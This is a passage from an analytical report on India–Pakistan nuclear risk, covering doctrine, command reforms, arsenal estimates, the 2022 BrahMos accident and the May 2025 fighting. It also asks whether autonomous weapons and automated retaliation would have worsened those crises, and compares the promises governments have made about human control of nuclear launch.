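India promises not to use nuclear weapons first, although its 2003 doctrine leaves open a nuclear response to a chemical or biological attack. India threatens massive retaliation for any nuclear strike. Sood explains that it does not distinguish between tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, and strategic ones, because the time available is so short and the population so dense. Its leaders see nuclear weapons as a deterrent to nuclear threats and expect conventional forces to handle other threats.

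India's no-first-use doctrine should reassure Pakistan in a conventional crisis, but only if Pakistan believes it. *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) notes a growing debate about India's commitment to the doctrine. The promise is also hard to check, because the missiles India needs for retaliation could be used to strike first.

In India, civilians control the decision to launch nuclear weapons. According to IMPRI's *India’s Reported Deployment of 12 Nuclear Warheads*, an analysis from an Indian research institute, a Political Council under the prime minister authorises nuclear use and the military's Strategic Forces Command carries it out. Outsiders know little about how this would work under pressure. SIPRI's *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* found that India has released only limited official information on its nuclear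 command and communications.

### Pakistan's doctrine and chain of command

Pakistan refuses to rule out using nuclear weapons first because it wants to deter India's larger conventional forces as well as its nuclear weapons. Khalid Kidwai, a retired general who advises Pakistan's nuclear command, reportedly repeated in 2024 that Pakistan "does not have a No First Use policy". Pakistan calls its approach "full spectrum deterrence", which Kidwai describes as having strategic, operational and tactical weapons with ranges from zero to 2,750 km, enough to reach all of India.

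The most controversial of these weapons is Nasr, a missile with a range of about 70 km. Kidwai has said that Pakistan developed it in response to "Cold Start", an alleged Indian plan to send eight or nine brigades into Pakistan within two to four days, before nuclear weapons came into play. Nasr is meant to convince India that even a limited invasion could turn nuclear. If Pakistan fired one at Indian troops on Pakistani soil, India would have to choose between massive retaliation, which could bring nuclear attacks on its own cities, and a smaller response than its doctrine calls for.

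Pakistan's National Command Authority, a committee of ministers and military chiefs chaired by the prime minister, decides on nuclear use. The Strategic Plans Division, a military-run secretariat, controls the movement of nuclear forces and carries out the committee's decisions.

A constitutional amendment in November 2025 reorganised the military side of this system. It gave the army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, the additional post of Chief of Defence Forces and abolished the post of chairman of the joint chiefs, who had coordinated the three services. The Gazette of Pakistan's *Pakistan Army (Amendment) Act, 2025* (2025) sets out the rules for a new post, Commander of the National Strategic Command. The prime minister appoints the commander from the army's generals for three years, on the army chief's recommendation, and no court may question the choice.

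General Aamer Raza became the first commander on 24 July 2026. According to The Quint's *General Aamer Raza’s Appointment Signals a New Military Order in Pakistan* (2026), an Indian opinion article, the post brings the strategic forces of the army, navy and air force under one headquarters, while the National Command Authority keeps the final say on nuclear use. In *Pakistan Names New Nuclear Command Chief*, Banerji (2026), a former Indian intelligence official, expects the head of the Strategic Plans Division to report to Raza, but this is a forecast rather than a published rule.

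On 20 August 2026 Pakistan's parliament gave the Chief of Defence Forces operational command of all three services. It also approved the National Assembly of Pakistan's *National Command Authority (Amendment) Act, 2026* (2026), which gives the joint chiefs' former role in the nuclear committee to the army chief and adds the new strategic commander as a member. The committee stays the same size because the army chief's old seat is removed. But the army now has two guaranteed seats, and one of the officers who hold them recommends the other's appointment and reappointment.

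Human restraint is strongest when several people must agree and each is free to refuse, as on the submarine B-59. The new rules make it harder to assume that the two army members would judge independently. National Herald's *Pakistan’s biggest military command overhaul since 1976 puts Munir at the top* (2026) reports that one retired general called the structure "unmistakably army-centric". Another, Naeem Khalid Lodhi, welcomed a real commander instead of a coordinator. A single commander could stop an operation by all three services more quickly, but one mistaken judgement could also affect all of them. The prime minister still chairs the committee, and the amendment does not transfer launch authority to anyone.

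### Arsenals, storage and readiness

Neither India nor Pakistan publishes the size of its nuclear arsenal. SIPRI estimated the following totals for January 2026, with China included because India also plans against it.

| Country | Warheads on missiles or at bomber bases | Warheads in storage | Total stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 12 | 178 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| China | 34 | 586 | 620 |

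The Federation of American Scientists also puts India's total at 190, but DT Next's *India's nuclear arsenal estimated at 190 warheads* reports that this includes about 30 for missiles still in production. Hans Kristensen works on both estimates, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent estimates would be. He and his colleagues think Pakistan could have around 200 warheads by the late 2020s.

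Analysts have long assumed that India keeps its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime, but Kristensen and Korda now think it may have begun to put a few warheads on a single submarine for occasional patrols. They infer this from the patrols themselves and from India's growing use of sealed canisters that both store and launch missiles, not from an official disclosure. In Pakistan, Khan (2026) treats the 12 deployed warheads as more significant than the growth of the arsenal in *CISS Strat View 2026*. The Indian think tank CAPSS (2026) also finds the deployed warheads the most striking part of the estimate, but presents deployment as something India may be starting to do.

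India's submarine force is growing. Indian media reported that its third nuclear-powered missile submarine, INS Aridhaman, entered service on 3 April 2026. The Arms Control Association's *India Commissions Third Ballistic Missile Submarine* (2026) describes three submarines as a crucial threshold for keeping one at sea at all times.

A hidden submarine gives India's leaders a reason to wait during a crisis. But putting warheads on missiles removes a physical barrier to accidental or unauthorised use, and the crew depends on a communications link that an enemy could attack.

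Pakistan may store its warheads disassembled. Samar Mubarakmand, who once ran the country's missile development organisation, said in 2013 that Pakistan kept each weapon in three or four parts, each in a different place, and would assemble them only at the last moment. This is an old statement by a former official, and the practice he described fits poorly with Nasr, a missile with a range of 70 km. Nasr has to be near the front, with its warhead attached, before it can stop an invasion. Indian troops could then overrun it or cut its communications.

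That danger creates pressure for pre-delegation, because a broken link could make Nasr useless if only Islamabad can release it. But giving local commanders that authority means one frightened officer could start a nuclear war. Neither government publishes its rules on this, so each has to guess whether attacking the other's headquarters would prevent a launch or pass the decision to someone else.

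### What each military has fielded or tested

The best public overview of military AI in the two countries is *AI is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, a commentary by the analyst Sahar Khan for APLN, a network of Asia-Pacific security experts. In 2019, India created a Defence AI Council, chaired by the defence minister, and a project agency. Indian forces now have automated air-defence networks, AI-assisted surveillance and counter-drone systems, and have tested loitering munitions. India has used Israeli-made Heron drones, while Pakistan has used Turkish TB2s and Chinese CH-4s.

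Pakistan's air force has set up AI research centres, and its army is investing in AI-assisted surveillance, cyber capabilities and drones. In its Golden Eagle exercise, completed in February 2026, the air force operated crewed aircraft alongside strike drones and loitering munitions, and combined them with cyber, space and electronic warfare in what APLN quotes as a "highly contested, congested and degraded environment".

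These descriptions show that both militaries have the organisations and equipment to develop more autonomous forces, but not how much the software decides. An "automated" air-defence network might combine radar tracks and recommend targets to an officer, or fire by itself. "AI-enabled" could refer to sorting sensor data or choosing what to attack.

In a degraded environment, jamming may cut the link between a loitering munition and its operator. The munition could then return, crash harmlessly, or carry on and attack without approval. The published account of the Golden Eagle exercise does not describe what the munition would do in that situation, although this matters more for human control than how it behaves when the link works.

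There is even less evidence about AI in nuclear command. Kristensen and Korda report a general assumption that nuclear-armed states use AI mainly for support work such as maintenance, training and routine monitoring. These systems are secret, so the assumption does not establish how India or Pakistan uses AI. APLN notes that neither country has signalled support for letting machines make nuclear decisions.

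### The stability-instability paradox

If two rivals are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, each may feel safer using limited force. The American political scientist Glenn Snyder described this problem in the 1960s. Scholars call it the stability-instability paradox, and it predicts fewer large wars but more small ones.

The Kargil conflict of 1999 is the usual South Asian example. Months after the two prime ministers met in Lahore, Pakistani soldiers occupied mountain positions on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. Sethi (2024), in *Southern Asia 26 Years After the Nuclear Tests Review*, argues that Pakistan believed its nuclear weapons would protect it from an Indian military response. India responded, but ordered its aircraft not to cross the line. In Sethi's account, nuclear weapons helped both to cause the conflict and to contain it.

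Pakistan's strategy depends on nuclear stability, but it also depends on India fearing that a large counter-attack could turn nuclear. Pakistan therefore keeps its threshold for nuclear use ambiguous and its short-range missiles visible. For the strategy to work, Pakistan has to judge the situation stable enough to take a risk while India judges it too unstable to respond in full, and both could easily be wrong at the same time.

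Akhtar applies the paradox to India instead. In Akhtar's view, Pakistan's nuclear weapons have prevented a major war, as intended, but India has taken advantage of this to make punitive strikes short of major war seem normal, and expects Pakistan to absorb them to avoid escalation. Akhtar argues that stronger conventional forces would reduce the pressure on Pakistan to invoke nuclear weapons. Pakistan's new Army Rocket Force Command, which handles conventional missiles, is meant to provide conventional options and separate them more clearly from nuclear forces. This separation will reassure India only if India can distinguish conventional missiles from nuclear ones.

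Sethi attributes more of the danger to Pakistan's support for militants and its threat to use tactical nuclear weapons early, but also counts India's greater appetite for military action among the strategies that make escalation more likely. Akhtar says that false claims and nationalist media can push leaders on either side to escalate. Both Sethi and Akhtar call for better communication between the two militaries.

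Their most important disagreement is about how vulnerable nuclear forces are. Sethi believes that India, Pakistan and China all have secure second-strike forces, so none could disarm another. Akhtar fears that Indian surveillance, precision missiles and missile defences will make Pakistan's forces less secure. If Sethi is right, Pakistan has little reason to use its nuclear weapons early for fear of losing them, and extra time for human judgement is valuable. But if Akhtar is right, even a careful Pakistani leader who had that time might decide to use them early. Both could be right, since Sethi describes the forces of 2024 and Akhtar is mainly concerned with where technology is heading.

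### Whether autonomy makes the paradox worse

APLN argues that AI sharpens the paradox even if it is never used in nuclear command, because better surveillance and faster reactions make conventional forces seem more vulnerable. Drones have become routine along the border and have made retaliation easier, but their origin can be unclear. A government might blame its rival for a drone that a militant group launched, and automated air defences might respond before anyone had checked where it came from.

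Suppose a government values a limited strike at 10 and a nuclear war at −1,000. The strike is worthwhile only if the chance that it leads to nuclear war is below 1%. If leaders think a drone strike carries a 0.5% risk of nuclear war, they expect a loss of 5 and go ahead. If unexpected interactions between drones and air defences make the true risk 2%, the expected loss is 20, more than the strike is worth. Autonomy worsens the paradox in this example because it makes force look safer than it is.

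There are good reasons to doubt that this is already happening. Sood finds that India's responses to militant attacks grew in intensity and scope from 2016 to 2025, and that Pakistan also responded more strongly in 2019 and 2025. Political choices, rather than autonomous weapons, could explain much of that trend. Sood also argues that leaders on both sides have been more restrained than outsiders recognise and have managed escalation rather well. In Lin-Greenberg's wargames, players who lost a drone escalated less than those who lost a crewed aircraft.

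These objections apply best to drones that people control, because a drone that chooses its own targets could also carry out an attack that neither government chose. The case against autonomy is therefore stronger than the case against drones in general, although nobody has yet measured how drones or autonomy affect the frequency of India–Pakistan crises.

### How China complicates India's choices

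India cannot plan its forces around Pakistan alone. China has more than three times as many warheads as Pakistan, and Beijing is about 3,780 km from New Delhi, more than five times as far as Islamabad. India developed the Agni-V missile, with a range of about 5,000 km, largely with China in mind. It has also tested the missile with several warheads that can strike separate targets.

Pakistan has to consider that India could use the same forces against it. Suppose India privately reserved half of its 190 warheads for China. The other 95 would be far fewer than Pakistan's 170, but Pakistan could not verify the division and might plan against all 190. South Asian Voices (2026) argues that India's moves towards greater readiness are primarily a response to China but inevitably alarm Pakistan. These moves also leave India better prepared to compete with Pakistan in taking risks during a crisis.

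China in turn develops weapons mainly to counter the United States, so an American programme can affect Pakistan through the responses of China and then India. Sood calls this a chain of loosely linked pairs. China also supplies weapons to Pakistan, and Akhtar thinks advanced Chinese systems may gradually weaken India's conventional advantage. Indian planners therefore have to consider Chinese technology on their borders with both China and Pakistan.

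India and China also have a disputed border, where they had a serious confrontation in 2020, yet Sood notes that neither has made nuclear threats. Sood attributes this partly to their no-first-use policies and partly to the limited stakes in the disputed area. The dangers that India and Pakistan face evidently depend on militant attacks and Pakistan's threat of early nuclear use as well as on a shared border.

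China makes it harder for India to limit autonomy in conventional weapons. A rule that a person must approve every drone attack might suit a crisis with Pakistan, but Indian commanders could fear that it would make them lose to faster Chinese systems in the Himalayas. India could adopt the rule only on the border with Pakistan, but the same drones could serve on the Chinese border too, and Pakistan could not easily tell which settings they were using. China could help by discussing such limits with India, but Sethi reports that Beijing refuses any nuclear dialogue because it does not recognise India as a nuclear-armed state.

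## The 2022 missile accident and the May 2025 fighting

An Indian missile hit Pakistan by accident in March 2022, and India deliberately fired missiles at Pakistan in May 2025. Neither event led to a wider war, and as far as is publicly known, people made the main decisions in both. The two events are South Asia's closest equivalent to a real-world test of the argument for human control, although much of the evidence comes from the Indian and Pakistani governments, which have reasons to mislead.

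### The missile that landed near Mian Channu

On the evening of 9 March 2022, an Indian air force unit accidentally fired a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia. The missile had no warhead. It damaged buildings near the Pakistani town of Mian Channu but injured nobody. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022) gives the timeline that Pakistan's military announced, in Pakistani time:

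- **18:43:43.** Pakistan's air force detects a fast object near Sirsa, 104 km inside India, heading south-west. After 70 to 80 km it turns north-west.
- **18:46:45.** The object crosses the border.
- **18:50:29.** It crashes, having flown 124 km inside Pakistan.

Pakistan's military called its own performance perfect. *The Missile Incident and Indian Misinformation*, published by the Pakistani think tank CASS, repeats the military's account that air-defence units tracked the missile continuously from launch as it flew at 40,000 feet and up to three times the speed of sound. Indian officials replied that the missile had taken off near Ambala, about 175 km from Sirsa, where Pakistan first reported it. The Federation of American Scientists considers Ambala more likely because India has a known BrahMos base near there and none near Sirsa. A BrahMos would cover 175 km in about three and a half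 minutes, so Pakistan may have missed the first third of the flight.

Pakistan's figures also do not fit together well. Covering 124 km in 3 minutes 44 seconds requires an average speed of about 550 metres per second, which is less than twice the speed of sound at that height. The missile may have slowed down before it crashed, but the officers may also have tracked it less accurately than they claimed. They thought it had been heading for an Indian firing range when it suddenly turned, but Indian defence sources said it was following the route it would have taken in a war.

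India could have explained the missile accident within minutes. Pakistani officials said India did not use the military hotlines, and NDTV, citing Bloomberg, reports that Indian air force officials moved to shut down missile systems instead. Pakistan announced the incident on 10 March. India did not comment until 11 March, when it blamed a technical malfunction and called the incident "deeply regrettable" (DW, 2022). In a statement the next day, *Indian official acceptance of “Accidental Firing” of Missile* (2022), Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs rejected "simplistic explanations" and demanded a joint investigation.

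### How people caused the launch

India's inquiry blamed human error rather than a malfunction. The air force dismissed three officers in August 2022 (Kadidal, 2022, *India fires three officers for accidental BrahMos launch*). One of them, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, went to court, and the air force revealed more of the inquiry's findings in its reply. The Defence Space's *IAF reveals reasons behind accidental BrahMos combat missile firing into Pakistan* reproduces an Economic Times report on that reply.

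A convoy was preparing to move live missiles as part of an inspection. The convoy's commander had not made sure the crew disconnected the combat connectors, which join each missile to the launch vehicle's electronics. The crew knew the connectors were still attached but did not stop the vehicle's commander from carrying out the "unsafe act" that launched the missile. The BrahMos does not seem to have a self-destruct mechanism, so nobody could correct the mistake after launch.

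Sharma alleged that other officers had overridden on-screen safety messages, including a bright red warning about firing a live weapon. The air force denied that the more senior officer he accused was responsible for the unit's operations, and rejected Sharma's claim that he could not have prevented the launch. If Sharma is right about the warnings, the software detected the error and people overrode it. Even if he is wrong, several people knew about the danger and none of them stopped the launch.

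Some analysts doubt that the launch was an accident. Writers for the Atlantic Council (2022) think it more likely that the missile's crew fired it without authorisation. Kazmi, a researcher at a strategic studies centre in Islamabad, thinks India most likely fired it deliberately, because crews normally move missiles in an inert state and this one had target data loaded. Both facts are also consistent with an accident. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that somebody may have entered the coordinates for an audit or exercise. A deliberate attack on a roadside near Mian Channu would also have had little military purpose.

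India encouraged such doubts by staying silent for two days and then changing its explanation. It also had a commercial reason to blame people rather than the missile, because it had just agreed to sell the BrahMos to the Philippines for about $375 million. A human decision is therefore easier for a rival to interpret than a machine's only if someone explains it quickly and the rival believes the explanation.

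### Why Pakistan did not retaliate

Pakistan seems to have come fairly close to firing back. Bloomberg's *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022) cites unnamed sources who said that Pakistan had prepared to launch a similar missile but held back because an initial assessment indicated something was wrong. Pakistan reportedly grounded all aircraft for nearly six hours and kept front-line bases and strike aircraft on high alert until 14 March.

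The Pakistani officers had good reasons to doubt that it was an attack. India had fired one missile, in a calm period, and it had hit nothing of military value. Petrov had reasoned similarly in 1983. Almost seven minutes passed between detection and impact, but the useful time for judgement came after the crash, when the officers could see the damage before deciding and waiting carried little risk.

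The same missile would have been much harder to dismiss in a crisis. On 10 May 2025 India deliberately fired BrahMos missiles at Pakistani air bases, and a stray one that night would have looked like part of the attack. A stray missile with a warhead could also have killed people, making restraint harder even after an apology. The Indian government's lawyer told the Delhi High Court in March 2023 that the 2022 accident could have led to war, according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*.

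### Four days in May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. The fullest early account of what followed is the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), by the American political scientist Christopher Clary. *Battlefield Lessons of Operation Sindoor* (Ladwig, 2026) adds evidence that emerged later.

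Shortly after midnight on 7 May, India attacked nine sites that it linked to militant groups. Two of them, Muridke and Bahawalpur, were deep in Pakistani Punjab, where India had not struck since the 1971 war. India avoided Pakistani military targets and called the strikes "focused, measured, and non-escalatory". According to studies that Ladwig cites, Indian officials also explained this to Pakistani contacts.

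Pakistan responded by attacking Indian fighters. It claimed to have shot down six, and Clary finds evidence for up to four. India's decision not to attack Pakistan's air defences on the first night probably made Indian aircraft easier to hit. India did not immediately retaliate for the losses.

On the night of 7–8 May Pakistan apparently sent drones towards 15 places in India, though it denied doing so. India replied the next morning with loitering munitions aimed at air-defence radars, including one in Lahore, and said it had acted in the "same domain, with the same intensity". Many Pakistanis had heard that their country had launched nothing, so they saw the reply as new aggression. The two sides repeated this exchange on the night of 8–9 May.

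Estimates of the number of drones vary widely. Ladwig cites an estimate of more than 300 in the first Pakistani wave and about 600 in the second. Layton (2025) reports India's assessment that it engaged about 600 in the whole conflict, using 750 short-range missiles and some 1,000 anti-aircraft guns. The drones did little visible damage. Many of the deaths occurred along the line that divides Kashmir, where the two armies fired artillery, mortars and small arms. Clary puts the deaths there at more than 50 and total deaths on both sides at under 200.

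On 9 May, a day after calling the conflict "fundamentally none of our business", US Vice President JD Vance phoned Modi to warn of a dramatic escalation. Kimball and Liang (2025), in *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*, cite reporting that American concern grew after India hit Nur Khan air base, but Vance called several hours before that attack. CNN's sources said that alarming intelligence had prompted the call. Clary speculates that American agencies may have seen preparations to fire ballistic missiles or a change in the readiness of Pakistan's nuclear forces.

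**10 May.** The fighting peaked overnight and ended that afternoon. These times are Pakistani, half an hour behind India's:

- **About 2:30.** India hits Nur Khan, in Rawalpindi, one of at least eleven sites it attacks that night and morning. Pakistan fires short-range ballistic missiles and larger attack drones at Indian bases during the same night, with little visible effect.
- **About 7:30.** Pakistan's military announces a meeting of its nuclear committee, the National Command Authority.
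- **About 8:00.** Washington publishes an account of a call between Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Pakistan's army chief, Munir.
- **8:45.** Pakistan's director of military operations calls the Indian counterpart on the hotline. Nobody picks up.
- **10:30.** Pakistan's defence minister says that no nuclear meeting has been scheduled.
- **15:00.** The two directors agree on a ceasefire, and President Trump announces it about two hours later.

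Ladwig puts a second wave of Indian strikes at around 10:00. If that is right, India attacked more air bases after Pakistan had started trying to call. India says the two militaries arranged the ceasefire themselves, while Pakistan thanked the United States for its help. Clary says Washington played a major role, especially in the final hours, but relayed messages between the two sides imperfectly.

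### How much control people had over the drones

In the May 2025 fighting, India used Israeli Harpy and Harop loitering munitions. Pakistan used Turkish Songar drones and, on the last night, larger Yiha-III attack drones. Ladwig describes the Harpy and Harop as able to find and attack radars that are transmitting. That capability would let a munition choose its own target, but neither Ladwig nor Clary establishes whether an operator approved each strike.

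Some Indian drones depended on human operators. *Deep Learning From Operation Sindoor* (Lalwani, Arya and Brostoff, 2026) reports that many of India's drones used open radio frequencies that were vulnerable to jamming. A drone with no link to its operator would not have had this weakness. But a link may carry only video or navigation data, so it does not prove that somebody approved the attack.

The Indian army's Akashteer air defence system combined sensor data and coordinated guns and missiles automatically, but here too crews may have approved each shot. The May fighting is therefore good evidence about how leaders behaved in a war with many uncrewed weapons, but it cannot show whether autonomous weapons are safe in such a war.

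India's experience with jamming also gives it a reason to reduce human control. Lalwani and colleagues report that the Indian army now plans to invest in more resilient data links and adaptive algorithms. Better links would help operators stay in control, but drones that can finish an attack without a link would need less human control.

### The 30 to 45 seconds at Nur Khan

In July 2025 Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, told a Pakistani news channel that the military had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the BrahMos missile heading for Nur Khan might be carrying a nuclear warhead. NDTV's *Had 30-45 Seconds To React* (2025) quotes him calling this "a dangerous situation" and reports his warning that a misunderstanding could have led Pakistan to launch a nuclear weapon.

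The figure is too short to be the whole flight time. A BrahMos flying low covers about 950 metres per second, so even from 100 km away it would need nearly two minutes. But the figure is plausible as the time between detection and impact, because the Earth's curvature hides low-flying missiles from radar. A ground radar can see a target at a distance of roughly

d = 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂),

where d is in kilometres and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the antenna and the missile in metres. If the antenna is 10 metres high and the missile flies at 30 metres, d is about 35 km, which leaves 37 seconds. The missile's actual height and route are not public. In 2022 Pakistan had nearly seven minutes because that BrahMos flew at 40,000 feet.

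Pakistani officers might honestly have worried that the missile carried a nuclear warhead, because Indian media often describe the BrahMos as nuclear-capable. Kazmi does too, but a US Air Force intelligence report lists the missile as conventional, and the Federation of American Scientists found no public evidence that it can carry a nuclear weapon.

Even so, nobody had to make a nuclear decision in those seconds. The only urgent choice was whether to try to shoot the missile down, and that choice did not depend on whether the warhead was nuclear. Pakistan would learn which it was within a minute, when the missile landed. Its own warheads were in storage, so it probably could not have launched a nuclear weapon in that time, and a launch would not have saved Nur Khan. A single nuclear explosion there would also have left most of Pakistan's nuclear forces intact.

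Pakistan did have reason to fear for its command system. Nur Khan shares a military area with the country's nuclear secretariat, the Strategic Plans Division, though Clary notes that the division's offices are more than a kilometre away. A nuclear warhead could have destroyed both. Pakistan could prepare for that by dispersing its leaders or setting up a second command post, which would be much safer than trying to identify a warhead in 45 seconds.

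Sanaullah did not say that anyone had proposed a nuclear launch. He is a politician and was speaking almost two months later, and Pakistan had an interest in showing that India's attack was reckless. The announcement about the National Command Authority came five hours after the strike, and three hours later the defence minister denied that any meeting was scheduled. Pakistan's leaders used or threatened to use their nuclear command system over a period of hours rather than seconds.

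### Careful control or good luck

Clary concludes that both governments calibrated their escalation and managed it adequately, despite some surprises. India began with militant sites, moved on to radars, and attacked air bases only on the last night. Neither side appears to have sent crewed aircraft into the other's airspace. India accepted a ceasefire while it had a military advantage, and Pakistan stopped although it could have claimed that it was its turn to respond. Supporters of human control would expect this restraint, because leaders revised their aims as the fighting changed.

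Joshua White, a former American official, is more sceptical. He argues in Brookings' *Lessons for the next India-Pakistan war* (2025) that much of the fighting was improvised and opportunistic, and that both sides afterwards began to claim they had carefully managed the risks. India did call its first strikes "measured", and an article in Small Wars Journal uses the same word for Pakistan's response.

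Analysts also disagree about who managed escalation on the Indian side. Ladwig credits tight political control, but Theatrum Belli's *Guerre indo-pakistanaise*, which summarises a Swiss study of the air war, reports that India's politicians set overall aims and left the management of escalation to the military. Both arrangements involve human control, but the second gives political leaders less opportunity to stop a militarily sensible attack that could look like an attempt to disarm Pakistan.

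India may have made such an attack on 10 May. In May 2025 Clary found minimal evidence for a rumour that India had hit a nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills, near Sargodha, and India's air force denied it. But Ladwig reports that satellite images later confirmed strikes on the entrances to underground complexes near Murid and Sargodha, and that the one near Sargodha reputedly holds nuclear warheads. India has not mentioned these strikes. There is no evidence that India was aiming at nuclear weapons, but Pakistan could not have been sure at the time that it wasn't.

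Both findings rely on the Swiss study. The Pakistani analyst Bilal (2026), in *Analysing the Misreading of Operational Outcomes*, accuses that study of amplifying India's narrative. His objection is weaker here, because India has tried to present its campaign as avoiding nuclear sites.

Restraint and luck together best explain the outcome. People on both sides chose limited targets and stopped when they could have continued, which luck alone does not explain. But they were also lucky that no missile hit a crowded building or a nuclear command post, and that Washington became involved before the worst night. Lalwani and colleagues report that India has concluded it can fight a conventional war below the nuclear threshold. If the outcome partly depended on luck, that conclusion could make the next crisis more dangerous.

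### Whether drones made force easier to use

India would probably have struck Pakistan after the Pahalgam attack even without drones. Its first strikes relied heavily on cruise missiles, bombs and artillery, and it had been responding more forcefully to militant attacks since 2016.

Drones had more influence on what happened next. Clary points out that the conflict could have ended on 7 May, when India had punished militant groups and Pakistan had shot down Indian aircraft. Drones let both sides continue without risking more pilots. They also let Pakistan attack and deny it, which made India's replies look unprovoked.

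India's explanation of its air-base strikes is the strongest evidence that drones contributed to escalation. Each drone raid was limited, but an Indian air marshal said after the ceasefire that "relentless attacks" by drones had persuaded India's leaders to strike where it would hurt. India's own drones also made those larger strikes easier by destroying or suppressing radars.

There is also evidence that drones had a calming effect. White observes that neither military reacted to the nightly raids with extreme alarm, and places drones in a "murky middle ground" between artillery and missiles. This fits the results of Lin-Greenberg's wargames. Without drones, India might have sent pilots against the radars or used cruise missiles sooner. Drones seem to have made it easier to keep fighting, but it is less clear that they made the fighting more severe.

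### The same events with automatic retaliation

If Pakistan had used software in 2022 to fire a conventional missile at a preset Indian target whenever an Indian missile crossed the border, the software would have fired at 18:46:45. That was almost four minutes before anyone could see that the BrahMos had no warhead and had hit nothing important. The assessment that something was amiss would have come too late to prevent the launch.

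Pakistan's cruise missiles are slower than the BrahMos. One travelling at 900 km/h would take about 17 minutes to fly 250 km, giving India a chance to shoot it down or to call Pakistan and explain the accident. Kazmi thinks India's S-400 air defences could have intercepted a Pakistani missile, but that the exchange might still have led to war. India's behaviour that evening suggests nobody would have called in time. If India had also automated its retaliation, one crew's mistake could have started a missile war that neither government had chosen.

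If retaliation had been automatic in May 2025, Pakistan would have answered the first Indian strikes with missiles instead of air combat and drones, and the kind of exchange that came on the last night would have happened sooner. The ceasefire would also have been harder to reach. By the morning of 10 May, neither side could be sure whose turn it was to respond. Leaders could treat that uncertainty as a reason to stop, but a program built to answer every strike would have continued until somebody switched it off.

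The threat of an automatic response might have deterred India from attacking in May 2025, and this is the best argument for automating retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz found that automated threats can make people more willing to back down. But no threat could have prevented the 2022 launch, because nobody in India's government had decided to attack.

With nuclear weapons, the outcome would depend on what triggered a launch. A system like Perimeter, which required evidence of nuclear explosions, would not have launched in 2022 or 2025, but one that launched as soon as its sensors detected an incoming missile could have started a nuclear war over an unarmed BrahMos.

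### The same events with automatic air defence only

Automatic air defence would have been much less dangerous. If Pakistan's defences had shot down the BrahMos in 2022, nobody would have died and India would have had nothing to retaliate for. But the defences might well have missed, since Lalwani and colleagues judge that Pakistan cannot currently defend itself against this missile.

The main danger of an automatic system would have been to other aircraft. Several airliners passed close to the missile's path, and Pakistan's military said it had not tried to shoot the missile down because its rules in peacetime differ from those in a crisis. A system set to fire automatically year-round would threaten thousands of flights to stop a very rare accident. People also fire on the wrong aircraft, as when India's air force shot down one of its own helicopters during the 2019 crisis with Pakistan.

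Automatic fire against small drones would probably have changed little in May 2025. India's defences already stopped most of them, which limited the damage and so helped to contain the crisis. Automatic fire would have been riskier on 7 May, when many crewed aircraft were flying and an error could have killed a pilot who was not part of the battle.

Automatic defences could also have helped the attacker. Pakistan mixed cheap decoys with better drones, apparently to make India waste ammunition and switch on radars that Pakistan could then locate. A system that switched on every radar and fired at every decoy would have revealed targets for Pakistan's next attack. Ladwig attributes much of India's success to using its radars sparingly and relying on other sensors. Software could follow the same policy, but only if its designers had anticipated Pakistan's tactic.

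## What rivals have promised about human control, and whether it can be checked

India and Pakistan have said publicly that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. So have China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a July 2026 factsheet. That leaves Israel, which does not confirm that it has nuclear weapons, and North Korea. A 2022 North Korean law orders an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an enemy attacks the country's command system, but does not specify whether people or machines would carry it out.

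The seven governments have made different promises, and none has offered its rivals a way to check them. The Arms Control Association finds no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put the principle of human control into practice.

### Promises about nuclear launch

In a nuclear launch, sensors and analysts inform the leaders, the leaders decide, and the forces carry out the decision. A promise of human control that covers only the decision would still allow software to produce the warning that leaders act on and to carry out their order.

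France, the United Kingdom and the United States made one of the broadest promises about human control in 2022, in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, a paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised human control of every action "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, but each government can choose which actions count as "critical". They also promised to maintain procedures "allowing leaders sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action" in a crisis. Without enough time, a leader's control may be only nominal. This promise fits poorly with the American option to launch on warning, which could leave a president only minutes to decide.

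Presidents Biden and Xi made a narrower statement in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirming the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before. Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to ‘no AI control over nuclear weapons’* reported that China's official summary made the same point.

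India's latest statement is similar. News India Times (2026) reports that on 19 October 2026 Manish Tewari, a member of parliament, told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons. In February India's foreign secretary had used a broader phrase, "decisions regarding nuclear weapons". That phrase could also cover decisions to assemble warheads or move launchers out of their bases, which leaders in South Asia would probably face before a decision to use the weapons.

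Pakistan told the United Nations that it supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" and urged all nuclear-armed states to endorse the principle. It also endorsed the "Blueprint for Action", which came out of a 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul and repeats the wording of the 2022 paper.

| Text | Informing leaders | Deciding | Carrying out the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
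| France, UK and US, 2022 | Critical actions | Implied | Critical actions |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Not covered | Yes | Not covered |
| Seoul blueprint, 2024 | Critical actions | Implied | Critical actions |
| Pakistan's statement to the UN | Not covered | Yes | Not covered |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US report, May 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
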